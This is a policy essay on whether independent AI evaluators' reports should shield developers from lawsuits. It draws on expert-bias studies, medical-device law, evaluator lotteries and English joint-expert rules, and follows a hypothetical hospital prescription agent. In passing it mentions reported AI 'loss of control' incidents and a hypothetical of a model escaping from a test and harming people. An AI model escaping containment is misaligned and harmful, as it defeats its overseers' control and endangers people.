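| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Agreement between them | Anthropic; narrower rights to publish |
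| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Terms differ | Agreement with OpenAI | Public, with redactions; Goodfire mainly reports to OpenAI |

### Do experts lean towards whoever hires them?

In 2013 Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues published an experiment in *Psychological Science* that isolates the effect of being hired by one side. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files with standard tools for predicting future crime, telling some that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores, and the gap was wider on the tool that left more to judgement.

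This supports taking the choice of examiner away from the parties, and it suggests why evaluators may be most biased when the test design leaves them the most discretion. But no group in the study believed a court had hired it, so the study could not show that a neutral appointment removes the bias. Scoring a prisoner's file also differs from testing software, although software tests can involve a lot of judgement too, as METR's three defensible ways of scoring cheating show.

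Bank supervision offers evidence about examiners whom the industry does not choose. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed in advance. *Inconsistent Regulators*, by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, compared the ratings the two gave the same banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. States with more lenient supervisors had higher rates of bank failure. The paper traced the difference in ratings partly to the weight that state supervisors gave to the local economy, and found no support for the idea that they were seeking jobs at the banks.

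So a public examiner may lean towards the appointing authority's interests, even when the bank has no say. A regulator that has staked its reputation on attracting AI companies might prefer a mild examiner, and one that has just suffered a scandal might prefer a harsh one. Appointment removes the developer's influence over who examines it, but the Gujarat experiment remains better evidence for accurate reports, because its researchers combined random assignment with re-checks by a second team.

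### When the judge always follows the expert

Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts, surveyed federal trial judges for their 1993 study *Court-Appointed Experts*. Only 86 of the 431 who replied had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706. The researchers asked those who had whether the disputed question was resolved in line with the expert's advice, and only two of the 58 answers were no.

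The judges may have had good reason to agree with the experts they appointed. Judges tend to appoint experts when they can't follow a technical dispute, and a good expert would usually be right. Some of the cases may have been one-sided before the expert was appointed. The judges were also describing their own cases from memory. Cecil and Willging did not measure how often the experts were correct, so their figure doesn't show whether the judges agreed sensibly or deferred too much.

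Even so, it implies that the courts had little chance of correcting an expert's error. Suppose appointed experts are wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, and courts depart from their advice in three or four. Even if every departure corrects an error, at least six errors remain. The expert's opinion is close to conclusive in practice, although no legislature has voted to make it so and it is legally one piece of evidence that either side may challenge.

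Suppose the judge in Allen's case appoints a computer scientist, who tests the agent on 1,000 records with typing errors and finds one failure. Jurors learn that the scientist works for neither side. Allen's lawyer shows them the hospital's logs, and the developer's lawyer replies that the court's own expert found the agent safe. Jurors may still find the logs more convincing, because they concern the fault that injured Allen. But her case would be harder to argue than if the expert were the developer's paid evaluator, whose motives she could attack.

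Rule 706 lets the judge decide whether to tell jurors that the court appointed the expert. Keeping this from them would make them less likely to defer to the expert, although they might then assume that the expert was another hired witness. A judge deciding without a jury would know anyway. The right to cross-examine is a better protection, but using it well takes money. The developer can pay specialists to find flaws in an appointed expert's method, while Allen's lawyer may not be able to afford them.

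### Scarcity, delay and political pressure

Few people can examine the most advanced models, and the developers have already engaged many of them. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo and Transluce have agreements with OpenAI. Under the Commission's test of independence, each of those contracts counts against the evaluator, though not necessarily enough to disqualify it. A judge looking for a neutral expert on OpenAI's models would face the same problem. This could happen soon, since ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

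A regulator or court could also choose examiners from universities or the Scientific Panel, but they may have less experience of testing unreleased systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations subcontract or form consortia, so that a firm with no ties to a developer could lead the examination and bring in the skills it lacks. The lead firm would have to disclose its subcontractors' contracts as well as its own.

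Even excellent examiners can have too much to read. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days in total on OpenAI's premises. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and admitted that those agents had much worse judgement than people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raises the same problem about METR's team at Anthropic. He says large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of practice, while METR's six people will spend most of their time keeping up. A public appointment would solve this only if the appointing authority also paid for more staff.

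Delay is a bigger problem for appointed examiners than for most others. The breast-implant scientists took about two and a half years, which did little to reduce their usefulness because the implants in question were not changing. An AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. The Commission's standing list should shorten the selection of examiners, and a resident team avoids that step. A lawsuit like Allen's concerns the version that caused the injury, so delay is tolerable if a court orders the developer to preserve that version.

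Politicians can also change what a public examiner looks for. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same year, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both kept testing for national security risks, but a government that wants to attract AI investment can narrow what its institute examines without changing any results. An expert appointed by a judge is better protected, because the judge sets the questions for one case and a minister can't replace the judge.

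### Drawing the examiner by lot

Approving a pool of qualified evaluators and drawing one at random for each examination could address several of these objections. It would prevent the developer from choosing a lenient firm and the regulator from repeatedly choosing a favourite. The draw should exclude firms with recent contracts with the developer, and the developer should pay into a fund at a fixed rate.

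Suppose the strict, middling and lenient evaluators from the Bayes' rule example share a market. If every developer chooses the lenient firm, 90 of every 100 unsafe systems pass. If a lottery gives each firm an equal chance of being assigned, about 57 pass on average, and the chance that a system with a favourable report is unsafe falls from 9.5% to 6.2%. A regulator that always appointed the strict firm would do better still, but a lottery avoids the risk that the regulator always appoints the lenient firm by mistake, which would be no improvement on letting developers choose.

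Assigning examiners by lottery also makes lenient firms easier to identify. When developers choose their examiner, a firm with a high pass rate may be lenient or may attract good clients. Under a lottery, every firm gets a similar mix of systems. If the strict and lenient firms each examined 200 systems, they would be expected to pass about 175 and 189. If the firms were equally strict, a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in 50. The regulator could then re-check the lenient firm's work or remove the firm from the pool.

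In May 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system for bond ratings. Senator Al Franken's amendment, which passed 64 to 35, would have had a board, instead of the issuer, choose the agency that gave a complex security its first rating. In the final law, Congress replaced the amendment with a study by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has not adopted an assignment system.

Current American proposals for AI would have the government approve a pool of evaluators but let developers choose among them. According to *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, the government would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), and each of the largest developers would hire its own. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary would then decide whether to restrict the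 model, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. These reports might expose developers that shop for lenient IVOs, but assigning IVOs at random would prevent them from doing so.

A lottery would work best for products like the prescription agent, where many developers sell similar systems and a competent software laboratory could learn to test them. For the largest models, the regulator would learn little about any evaluator's strictness from a handful of releases each year. If five firms could do the work and three had recent contracts with the developer, the lottery would choose between the other two.

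## Is there a good case for making some reports conclusive?

Supporters of conclusive reports think some AI reports could be good enough to settle the matter. Choosing evaluators by lottery or public appointment might make them stricter, and the stricter the evaluator, the less a court gains by reopening its report. A trial also costs money and can replace a right answer with a wrong one. The case for conclusive reports is strong in small disputes between companies, and American medical device law provides a precedent. The case is much weaker for a private report that would stop Ruth Allen from proving that the prescription agent failed.

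### What finality could buy

A developer that knows a favourable report will hold up in court can estimate its legal costs before it invests. Ball (2025) makes this argument in full in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, though he wrote in his own name. He points to the 1980s, when American courts had made it much easier to sue manufacturers. Makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, and some local governments, could not afford insurance or could not get it at all. Ball fears something similar for AI, because judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first real safety standards in whichever cases happened to reach them. He thinks one bad ruling could set American developers back by far more than a month in their competition with China.

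Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in injury litigation reaches the victims. The federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays people harmed by vaccines through an administrative process, passes on about 85%.

Making reports conclusive would also give developers a reason to commission them. California lets developers decide whether to be evaluated, and an unfavourable report can go before a jury, so a cautious lawyer might advise against commissioning one. Protection from lawsuits would change that advice. It could also persuade a developer to open its records to the evaluator, if the protection depended on a thorough examination.

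Expert evaluators also have the advantage over juries of judging a system before anyone knows where it will fail. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, participants considered a city's decision about whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those who did not know what happened next thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense, while most of those who learned that a flood had followed thought the city was negligent for not paying. Allen's jurors will know about the two women with the same name, so the missing test will look obvious to them.

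However, hindsight makes it hard to judge whether a careful developer would have thought of identical names. It interferes much less with checking whether the agent stopped in 995 of every 1,000 uncertain cases, since anyone with the logs can count. The argument from hindsight therefore supports deferring to experts on what care was reasonable more than it supports refusing to look at the logs.

The last advantage is that courts would not have to try the same technical question repeatedly. Because a judgment normally binds only those who took part, a developer that defeats one injured patient must start again against the next. But since *Parklane Hosiery Co. v. Shore* (1979), federal judges have had discretion to let new claimants rely on a point the defendant has already lost. If 20 patients sue over the same alleged fault and the developer has a 90% chance of winning each case, it will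 lose at least once about 88% of the time, assuming the verdicts are independent. Judges can refuse to let new claimants rely on a loss that conflicts with earlier verdicts, and they can pool the evidence, as they did in the breast-implant litigation. Pooling saves much of the expense without stopping anyone from challenging the experts.

### Ball's exchange of testing for protection

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit the developers of the most advanced AI systems once a year. Joining would be voluntary. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for wrongful injury or loss) over harm that other people caused by misusing their models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to defraud pensioners, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. Ball compares this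 to the telephone system, where victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company.

A developer would lose this protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It would remain liable if its own model escaped from a test and harmed people, or if it breached civil rights or consumer protection statutes. The certifier could withdraw the protection from a developer that broke its standards. If the commission revoked a negligent certifier's licence, all the certifier's clients would lose their protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball wants this threat to keep developers away from lenient certifiers.

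It might also make the commission hesitate. In replies to readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball accepted that revoking a licence would be very expensive for a state and that the harm would have to be quite bad to justify it. A certifier that was merely lenient could probably keep its licence for some time.

Ball's plan would do little for the developer in Allen's case, because the hospital used the agent as the developer sold it and the agent chose the wrong patient. To be protected, the developer would have to persuade a court that the hospital misused the agent by letting it send orders without a person's approval. The first version of SB 813, since abandoned, would have protected the developer from Allen's claim, so some objections to that bill don't apply to Ball's narrower plan.

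He was also willing to weaken the protection. Above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage, a certified developer might have only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. Another option he mentioned was to make a developer liable after the fact if the harm was egregious enough for it to lose its certificate.

One reader raised the case of a certified financial agent that cheats elderly clients out of millions of dollars. If the developer stays immune, the clients go uncompensated. If the fraud cancels the certificate and exposes the developer to lawsuits, certification hasn't removed much of the developer's risk. Ball replied that the outcome would depend on the facts, including who deployed the agent, and that so serious a failure would probably point to wrongdoing by the developer. That is sensible, but it means the parties would still have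 to argue in court about the developer's conduct. Each exception that helps injured people also reduces the certainty that was supposed to attract investment.

A rule that stops injured people from suing can leave them better off if it gives them another way to get compensation. The vaccine programme does this with a public fund. Ball uses the programme to show how wasteful lawsuits are, but his outline has no fund, so victims of misuse would get nothing if they could not find the criminal or he had no money.

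### Hadfield and Clark's licensed regulators

Ball took much of his inspiration from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They too want competing private bodies to oversee AI, because they doubt that governments can write technical rules quickly enough. But they would legally require companies to buy this oversight from a licensed private regulator. Because testing would be compulsory, lawmakers would not need to encourage it by offering protection from lawsuits.

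In their scheme, the government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators work out how to achieve it. The government then checks the results, for example by auditing random samples of a bank's transactions to see how much money laundering the bank's regulator missed. If there was too much, it could suspend or revoke the regulator's licence. Private regulators would compete on price and efficiency, and the threat of losing their licences would keep them from competing on leniency.

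Hadfield and Clark give the government this role because they object to leaving value judgements to industry bodies. Everyone agrees that boilers should not explode, so engineers can write boiler standards by themselves. But people disagree about how much risk or unfairness to accept in exchange for a useful AI system, and they need a way to hold whoever decides accountable. In Allen's case, the developer, its insurer and the hospital decided that the agent could guess wrongly in up to five of every 1,000 uncertain cases. This bears on whether a report should be final, because even a flawless one would show only that the agent met a standard these companies had found acceptable.

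Hadfield and Clark also describe how such schemes fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the law shielded credit rating agencies from liability for mistaken ratings, and no public body formally oversaw them. The American aviation regulator had too little money to supervise Boeing's checks of its own 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed. The scheme also needs enough developers to keep several private regulators in business, and there may be too few building the most advanced models. Their article makes a good case for using licensed evaluators, but the examples count against protecting the evaluators' findings from scrutiny.

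### The approval that barred a lawsuit

The US Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008) is the best precedent for developers who want finality. Charles Riegel needed emergency surgery in 1996 after a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in his coronary artery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law, but the Court held by eight votes to one that their claims were barred because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had examined and approved the catheter. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists negligence in design, testing, manufacturing and labelling among the claims that such an approval can block.

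The Court relied on the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, a federal statute that forbids states to set safety requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A New York jury's verdict that the catheter needed a safer design would amount to an extra requirement. Justice Antonin Scalia added that juries see the patients a device has injured but not those it has helped. Allen's jurors, likewise, will not see the people who got their tablets on time because the agent was quick.

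Several things made the FDA's approval strong enough to have this effect. Congress wrote the restriction on the states into the statute after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device introduced in 1970, had caused serious infections and several deaths, and after California and other states had begun to regulate devices themselves. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application of this kind, weighed each device's benefits against its risks, and could refuse to allow its sale. After approval, Medtronic needed the FDA's permission for any change that affected safety. It also had to report injuries, and the FDA could withdraw its approval.

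The depth of the review mattered a great deal. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had considered the same statute and allowed Lora Lohr to sue over a failed pacemaker. The FDA had cleared part of the pacemaker because it was substantially equivalent to an older product. Such reviews took about 20 hours on average and compared the new device with the old one without establishing that either was safe.

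The report on the prescription agent looks more like the clearance in *Lohr*. The evaluator ran 1,000 simulated renewals and could not keep the agent off the market. Nothing in the report stopped the developer from changing the agent a week later. A good contract could fill some of these gaps, such as by requiring hospitals to report failures, but it could not give the evaluator a public authority's power to investigate and punish. The Supreme Court relied partly on that power in *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), when it stopped injured patients from suing a consultant for allegedly deceiving the FDA. An evaluator that caught the developer lying could withdraw its report, and perhaps sue.

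*Riegel* also gives developers only limited support, because the Court said that a state may still award damages when a manufacturer breaks the federal requirements. A patient can't argue that the FDA should have demanded a stronger balloon, but can argue that Medtronic made this balloon weaker than the approved design. Under the same rule, Allen couldn't argue that the agent should have stopped in 999 cases out of 1,000, but she could still use the logs to show that it stopped in fewer than 995. *Riegel* is therefore a precedent for making a public standard final, but a poor one for treating a private finding that a particular product met its standard as final.

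Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected even to this limited finality in her dissent. She thought Congress had meant to replace the states' own approval schemes, not to take away injured patients' right to sue.

### What compliance usually proves

For most products, following the safety rules helps a manufacturer defend a lawsuit but does not guarantee that it wins. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, summarises the usual approach in section 4 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). If a product breaks a safety statute or regulation, it is defective with respect to the risks that rule was meant to reduce. If it complies, the jury may take that into account and still find the product defective. The difference makes sense because safety rules usually set a minimum.

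The commentary on section 4 allows a court, as an occasional exception, to treat compliance as settling the question when the rule is recent, addresses the specific issue in the case, and came from a full, fair and expert process. If the manufacturer gave the agency false information or withheld something important, compliance deserves little or no weight.

Section 4 is about rules made by governments, and Allen's evaluator would struggle to qualify even if the section covered private standards. The standard was recent, but the test left out patients with identical names, which is the issue in her case, and only people who wanted to sell, insure or use the agent helped set the standard. If a public agency had set the standard after hearing from patients, and the evaluator had tested identical names specifically, a developer would have a respectable argument that the court should not reconsider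 whether the standard was strict enough.

### What a shield would discourage

Weil's objection, that a developer with a shield does only what earns it, matters most after the evaluation ends. Suppose that two months later the developer notices in its own data that the agent sometimes confuses patients with identical names. The evaluator did not test for this, so fixing it would not improve the report, and a conclusive report would already protect the developer from claims. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee made a similar point about SB 813's original shield, which they thought would set a ceiling on safety. Ball's exception for gross negligence would help in the patient example, since ignoring a known danger might well qualify, but it would not help if the developer had stopped looking for faults.

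Ball answers that lawsuits are a weak incentive anyway. He says companies tend to ignore risks large enough to bankrupt them, because there seems to be little point in preparing. That is a fair point about catastrophes, but an injury like Allen's would cost the developer perhaps $2 million, which is enough to notice but not enough to ruin a sizable company.

Making reports conclusive would also preserve errors that a lawsuit might reveal. Every hospital that buys the agent runs nearly the same software, so a gap in the evaluator's tests puts patients at risk in all of them. Allen's lawyer obtained the logs because they could help Allen win. If the report had barred Allen's claim, the lawyer would have had no reason to ask for them, and the other hospitals might not have learned of the fault until their own patients were hurt.

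AI standards also go out of date much faster than a catheter's design. Ball himself observes that developers update their models almost weekly, so a certificate based on an annual audit could span about 50 updates. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to lapse after each significant change. If the protection lapsed in the same way, a developer that fixed a dangerous fault would be unprotected until the evaluator returned. The evaluator could approve urgent repairs quickly if it had enough staff to examine them properly.

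### When is a challenge worth its cost?

These arguments can be combined into a rough test. The law should allow challenges to a report when

(chance the report is wrong) × (chance a challenge corrects it) × (loss avoided) > cost of allowing challenges

The illustrative figures below use the error rates calculated earlier for a strict, a middling and a lenient evaluator, with a challenge correcting half of the errors. The first column of benefits is for an AI system that would cause a $1 billion loss if it were unsafe. The second is for a $100,000 fee dispute between a hospital and a developer.

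| Evaluator | Chance a favourable report is wrong | Benefit of allowing challenges, $1 billion loss | Benefit, $100,000 dispute | Smallest loss that justifies a $30,000 challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2.3% | $11 million | $1,100 | $2.6 million |
| Middling | 6.6% | $33 million | $3,300 | $900,000 |
| Lenient | 9.5% | $48 million | $4,800 | $630,000 |

If experts and lawyers for a large challenge cost $5 million, the law should allow the challenge even against the strict evaluator's report. In the fee dispute, $30,000 in costs would far exceed the benefit whichever evaluator the parties had chosen, so they would do better to accept the report as final. On these figures, even a dispute as large as the $3 million fuel oil case would justify spending only about $35,000 to challenge a strict inspector, or $100,000 to challenge a middling one, and the trial and appeal probably cost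 more. The loss in a dispute like that also only moves money between two traders who had agreed to the risk in advance.

The test, applied mechanically, would also turn Allen away. Half of 2.3% of a $2 million injury is about $23,000, much less than the cost of a trial. But those error rates describe an average favourable report, and 11 failures in 14 attempts contradict hers. If the logs raise the chance that the report is wrong to 80%, the benefit of hearing her rises to $800,000. Under a rule that made the report conclusive, the court would ignore the logs and treat her case as an average one. In the fee dispute, the benefit would be only $50,000 even if the report were certain to be wrong.

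People can disagree about how to count Allen's loss. A verdict in her favour makes the developer pay for an injury that has already happened, so an economist might count only the future injuries that the verdict prevents. Others would say that Allen is owed a hearing even if it costs more than it saves. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but the case for finality is somewhat stronger on the economist's view.

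Challenges can also overturn correct reports, and the test has to include that cost. Suppose courts wrongly reject 5% of the strict evaluator's correct reports, and each mistake keeps a useful system off the market at a cost of $100 million. That adds about $4.9 million to the $5 million in legal costs, bringing the total to $9.9 million, while the benefit of allowing challenges is about $11 million. If the courts made slightly more mistakes, or the evaluator slightly fewer, conclusive reports would be better. With a middling evaluator, the benefit of allowing challenges is $33 million, still well above the cost. The case for finality in large disputes therefore depends on having a very good evaluator, and nobody has yet measured the error rates of AI evaluators well enough to identify one.

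Making reports conclusive would also raise the error rate, because developers would have more reason to choose lenient evaluators. If every developer moved to the lenient firm, the value of allowing challenges in the $1 billion example would rise from $11 million to $48 million. A legislature applying this test should therefore use the error rate it expects after the rule takes effect.

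## What should it take to overturn a report?

A right to challenge the evaluator's report would not help Ruth Allen much if she couldn't see how the evaluator tested the prescription agent, or if the time limit ran out before the agent injured her. A legislature that allows challenges has to decide who may bring one, on what grounds, how much they must prove, which records they may see and when the report expires. English courts have answered many of these questions for experts whom both sides of a lawsuit choose together. They let an unhappy party seek more information if it has a real reason, and an outsider like Allen, who had no say in choosing the evaluator, should not need a stronger one. Unfavourable reports need a different rule, because an evaluator has little to gain from inventing a fault in its client's product.

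### How English courts treat a joint expert

A single joint expert is one whom two or more parties to a lawsuit, including the claimant, instruct together. Under rule 35.7 of the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, a judge can order the parties to use one expert on an issue and, if they can't agree on a name, can pick one from their list. Under rule 35.8, each party can send the expert instructions but must copy them to the others. The parties normally share liability for the fee, but the expert's duty to the court overrides any obligation to whoever pays.

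Allen's evaluator doesn't fit this definition, because she had no say in choosing or instructing it. The English rules are still a useful model, because they show how much room for challenge a court gives people who did have a say.

The leading case is *Daniels v Walker* (2000). The claimant was severely injured in a road accident, and the defendant admitted liability but disputed whether the claimant needed full-time or part-time care. According to the Law Gazette, the two sides jointly instructed an occupational therapist, but the defendant disliked her recommendations and the judge refused to let him use another expert. The defendant also objected to the instructions the claimant had sent the therapist, according to isurv's *Daniels v Walker*. The Court of Appeal allowed him to obtain his own report.

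Lord Woolf described a joint report as the first step in a substantial case. If a party then wants more information before deciding whether to challenge the report, and its reasons "are not fanciful", the court should normally let it get that information. Parklane Plowden's *Part 1 expert evidence additional expert evidence following a joint report* quotes this test and notes that the judge keeps a discretion. The threshold can be so low because obtaining a second opinion is a separate step from using it at trial. Mosby's (2024) *The Single Joint Expert and Lord Woolf's staggered approach* summarises a later case in which a judge had barred a party from relying on its own expert. The appeal judge found the decision premature because the first judge did not yet have the evidence needed to make it.

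This would let Allen's expert examine the agent before anyone decided whether the jury should hear the results. But a right to a second expert is worth much less to someone who can't afford one. The person who benefited in *Daniels* was a defendant, and British drivers normally have an insurer to pay for their experts.

English courts also discourage private contact. In *MP (a child) v Mid Kent Healthcare Trust* (2001), the Court of Appeal said that a joint expert should not meet one party without the other. AI evaluators could hardly follow that rule, since they need the developer's engineers to explain the system. But they could keep their drafts and a note of every change the developer asked for, so that an outsider can later see what happened in private meetings.

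### Putting the criticism to the expert

A challenger also has to give the expert a fair chance to answer. Peter Griffiths fell ill at an all-inclusive hotel in Turkey in 2014 and sued the travel company TUI. His expert, the microbiologist Hugh Pennington, concluded in a short report that contaminated food or drink from the hotel was the probable cause. TUI called no expert and did not cross-examine Pennington, but in its closing argument it attacked the gaps in his report, such as his failure to rule out a meal at Birmingham airport. The trial judge dismissed the claim.

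The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that result in *TUI UK Ltd v Griffiths* (2023). Lord Hodge held that a party must normally cross-examine a witness, including an expert, on any important point it wants the judge to reject, and that TUI's tactics had denied Griffiths a fair trial. The case went through four courts over an illness the trial judge had valued at £29,000 plus the cost of care, which is a strong practical reason to raise criticisms early.

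The rule has exceptions, and some would help Allen. A judge can reject an expert's bare assertion without cross-examination. A certificate that only declares that the agent "meets the standard" would be a bare assertion, because, in a line Hodge quotes, "what carries weight is the reasoning, not the conclusion". A judge can also reject an opinion if the facts at trial contradict those the expert relied on. The hospital's logs may contradict the evaluator's assumption that uncertainty came from misspelt names and missing birth dates. Allen's lawyer should still question the evaluator, because a report with thin reasoning is not a bare assertion, and Pennington's thin report survived.

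Hodge also discusses an earlier case, *Coopers Payen* (2003), in which an eyewitness contradicted a joint expert. The Court of Appeal accepted that the judge could weigh the expert's opinion against the rest of the evidence, but added that it is hard to imagine a court finding a joint expert wrong when the expert is the only witness on a topic. An outsider therefore needs another source of facts. Without the logs, Allen could lose even after an excellent cross-examination of the evaluator.

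The cheapest tool is a written question. Rule 35.6 lets a party put questions to an expert once, within 28 days of receiving the report, to clarify it, and the answers become part of the report. TUI did this, but according to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary* (2023), its questions did not focus on the points it later criticised. Allen's lawyer could ask how many of the 1,000 test cases involved two patients with the same name and date of birth. The answer, "none", would then be part of the developer's own evidence.

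### Who may challenge, and how much must they prove?

A regulator should be able to re-examine a report at any time, without giving a reason, because the public relies on the regulator's judgement. The developer, insurer and hospital have whatever rights their contract gives them. An injured outsider should be able to challenge the report whenever somebody uses it against her.

Rival developers and people the agent hasn't injured, such as patients at other hospitals, are a harder case. They may know of a real fault, but if each of them could demand a hearing, a competitor could tie up a good product for years. They should be able to send evidence to the regulator and the evaluator, and the evaluator should have to reply in writing.

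The law also needs separate thresholds for opening a challenge and for winning it. Lord Woolf's test suits the first. A patient's distrust of AI would not be enough to meet it, but 11 failures in 14 attempts easily would. To win, the challenger should have to show at most that the report is more likely wrong than right. American law sometimes demands "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a considerably higher standard. Applying it here would leave many wrong reports in place, because the developer usually holds the evidence that would expose them.

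The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill on the largest AI developers, applies this stricter standard to lawsuits against evaluators. People could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing proof. Small firms may be unwilling to take on the work without this protection. But if people can't sue the evaluator for carelessness, they need to be able to challenge its report when they sue the developer, or nobody will answer for a careless report.

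### Six grounds for challenging an AI report

Naming specific grounds for challenging a report is useful, even though a general right to argue that the evaluator was wrong would cover most disputes. Some of those grounds should remove the report's special weight before anyone argues about whether the agent is safe.

| Ground | What the challenger shows | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed conflict | The evaluator had a financial tie to the developer that the report omits | The report loses any presumption |
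| Withheld access | The developer refused relevant material and the report doesn't say so | No presumption on the points the material concerned |
| False information | The developer misled the evaluator about something that mattered | The developer can't rely on the report, but others can use it against the developer |
| Harm outside the scope | The tests left out the kind of case that caused the harm | No presumption about that harm |
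| Material change | The model, its data or its setting changed after the test | No presumption until a new test |
| Later incident | The system fails more often than the standard allows | The regulator orders a new test |

An outsider who discovers an undisclosed conflict shouldn't have to prove that it changed the result. That is almost impossible to prove, whereas the evaluator could have disclosed the conflict in one sentence. When an evaluator does disclose a conflict, the jury can take it into account.

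Missing access is similar. The FRONTIER Act would require a report to describe any material limit on its scope or on the information available to the IVO. If the evaluator never saw the agent's code, readers need to know that so they don't trust the report too much.

Connecticut's pilot programme, which takes effect on 1 October 2027, will exclude a verification if the developer misled the verifier, acted recklessly or skipped a repair the verifier required. But a hospital that relied honestly on the same report should still be able to use it to show care in choosing the agent, even though the report no longer proves anything about the agent.

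Scope will probably cause the most argument. Connecticut will also admit a verification only to the extent that the lawsuit concerns a specific harm or risk within the scope the state approved, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). The developer would describe the scope as "identifying patients", which includes Allen's accident, while Allen would describe it as "misspelt names and missing birth dates", which doesn't. But almost every accident involves some untested detail, so defining the scope that narrowly would make any report useless. A judge could ask whether the untested case was a normal part of the agent's work. The agent met patients with identical names and birth dates 14 times in a month at one hospital, so Allen should win this argument.

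If a model has changed since the test, the developer should have to explain why the change didn't matter, since the developer has the version history. Connecticut will require verifiers to have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, intended use or deployment context. The customer may also cause such a change. If the hospital joined the shared record system after the test, the deployment context would have changed, and the developer might not know unless the contract required the hospital to tell it.

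A single accident proves little about the report. An agent that just meets the standard fails in five of every 1,000 uncertain cases, so it has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 200. Such an agent would fail four or more times in 200 only about 2% of the time, so a regulator could reasonably require a new test at that point. It should investigate after the first severe injury, without assuming that the evaluator made a mistake.

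### Trade secrets and the cost of a second test

Allen needs the evaluator's instructions, its test cases and raw results, the drafts, and a list of what the developer refused to provide. The developer will object that some of this is secret, and it may be right. English courts handle a similar problem in stages. An expert's report must state the substance of all material instructions. The judge orders disclosure of the documents themselves only if there are reasonable grounds to think that statement inaccurate or incomplete. Under rule 35.9, a judge can also order a party that has information the other side can't reasonably get to write it down and hand it over.

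Courts could protect AI secrets in the same way. Allen's lawyer could see how many test cases fell into each category, which would reveal that cases with identical names were missing. Her expert could read the test cases on the evaluator's premises under a duty of confidence. The evaluator would also want to keep them private, because a developer that saw them could train the next version to pass. If the developer refuses even these terms, it can keep its secret but should lose the presumption.

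The FRONTIER Act's safeguards would mostly help officials. Federal officials could read the full reports, and they or participating state attorneys general could ask the Commerce Department to review an excessive redaction within 30 days. The bill would give injured people no such right, and it would exempt the government's copies from freedom of information requests.

The second obstacle is money. Building another simulated hospital could cost more than Allen can afford, but the evaluator already has one. A judge could order the evaluator to run 200 extra cases chosen by Allen's lawyer, while somebody from her side watches. The developer should pay, because it is relying on the report. It would also have to preserve the version that injured her. The judge could limit the cost, as English judges can with a joint expert's fee, and make Allen pay if she brought the challenge in bad faith.

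The evaluator has some interest in defending its earlier work, though a result like 150 failures out of 200 would be hard to disguise. If Allen prefers a different tester, a university laboratory might help free or for a small fee. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research that follows established practice, which would make a university less afraid of being sued by the developer.

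### How long should a report stand?

A report should remain valid until a fixed date, a material change or a run of failures, whichever comes first. The FRONTIER Act would require an assessment at least every six months. If an IVO decided between assessments that its favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have to tell the government and the developer within seven days. That puts the duty to correct a report on the firm that wrote it, so correction doesn't depend on an injured person finding a lawyer. The evaluator can do this only if it hears about problems, so hospitals and developers would have to send it their incident reports.

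An expired report should lose only its special weight. A jury could still hear that the agent passed a test last year and decide how much that matters. If the developer must urgently fix a fault in the agent, the report could stay in force for another 30 days while the evaluator checks the repair. Otherwise developers would have a reason to delay repairs.

Companies that chose the evaluator need a deadline for reopening payment, and 28 days, the limit in English courts for written questions to an expert, seems reasonable. The same deadline would be absurd for Allen, who had no reason to read the report until she became ill eight months later. Her time limit should start when the developer uses the report against her.

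### Why an unfavourable report should count for more

An evaluator that gives its client a failing result risks losing future work, so it will usually check that result carefully before reporting it. American courts use similar reasoning to admit some out-of-court statements that damaged the speaker's own interests, on the theory that people rarely make such statements unless they are true.

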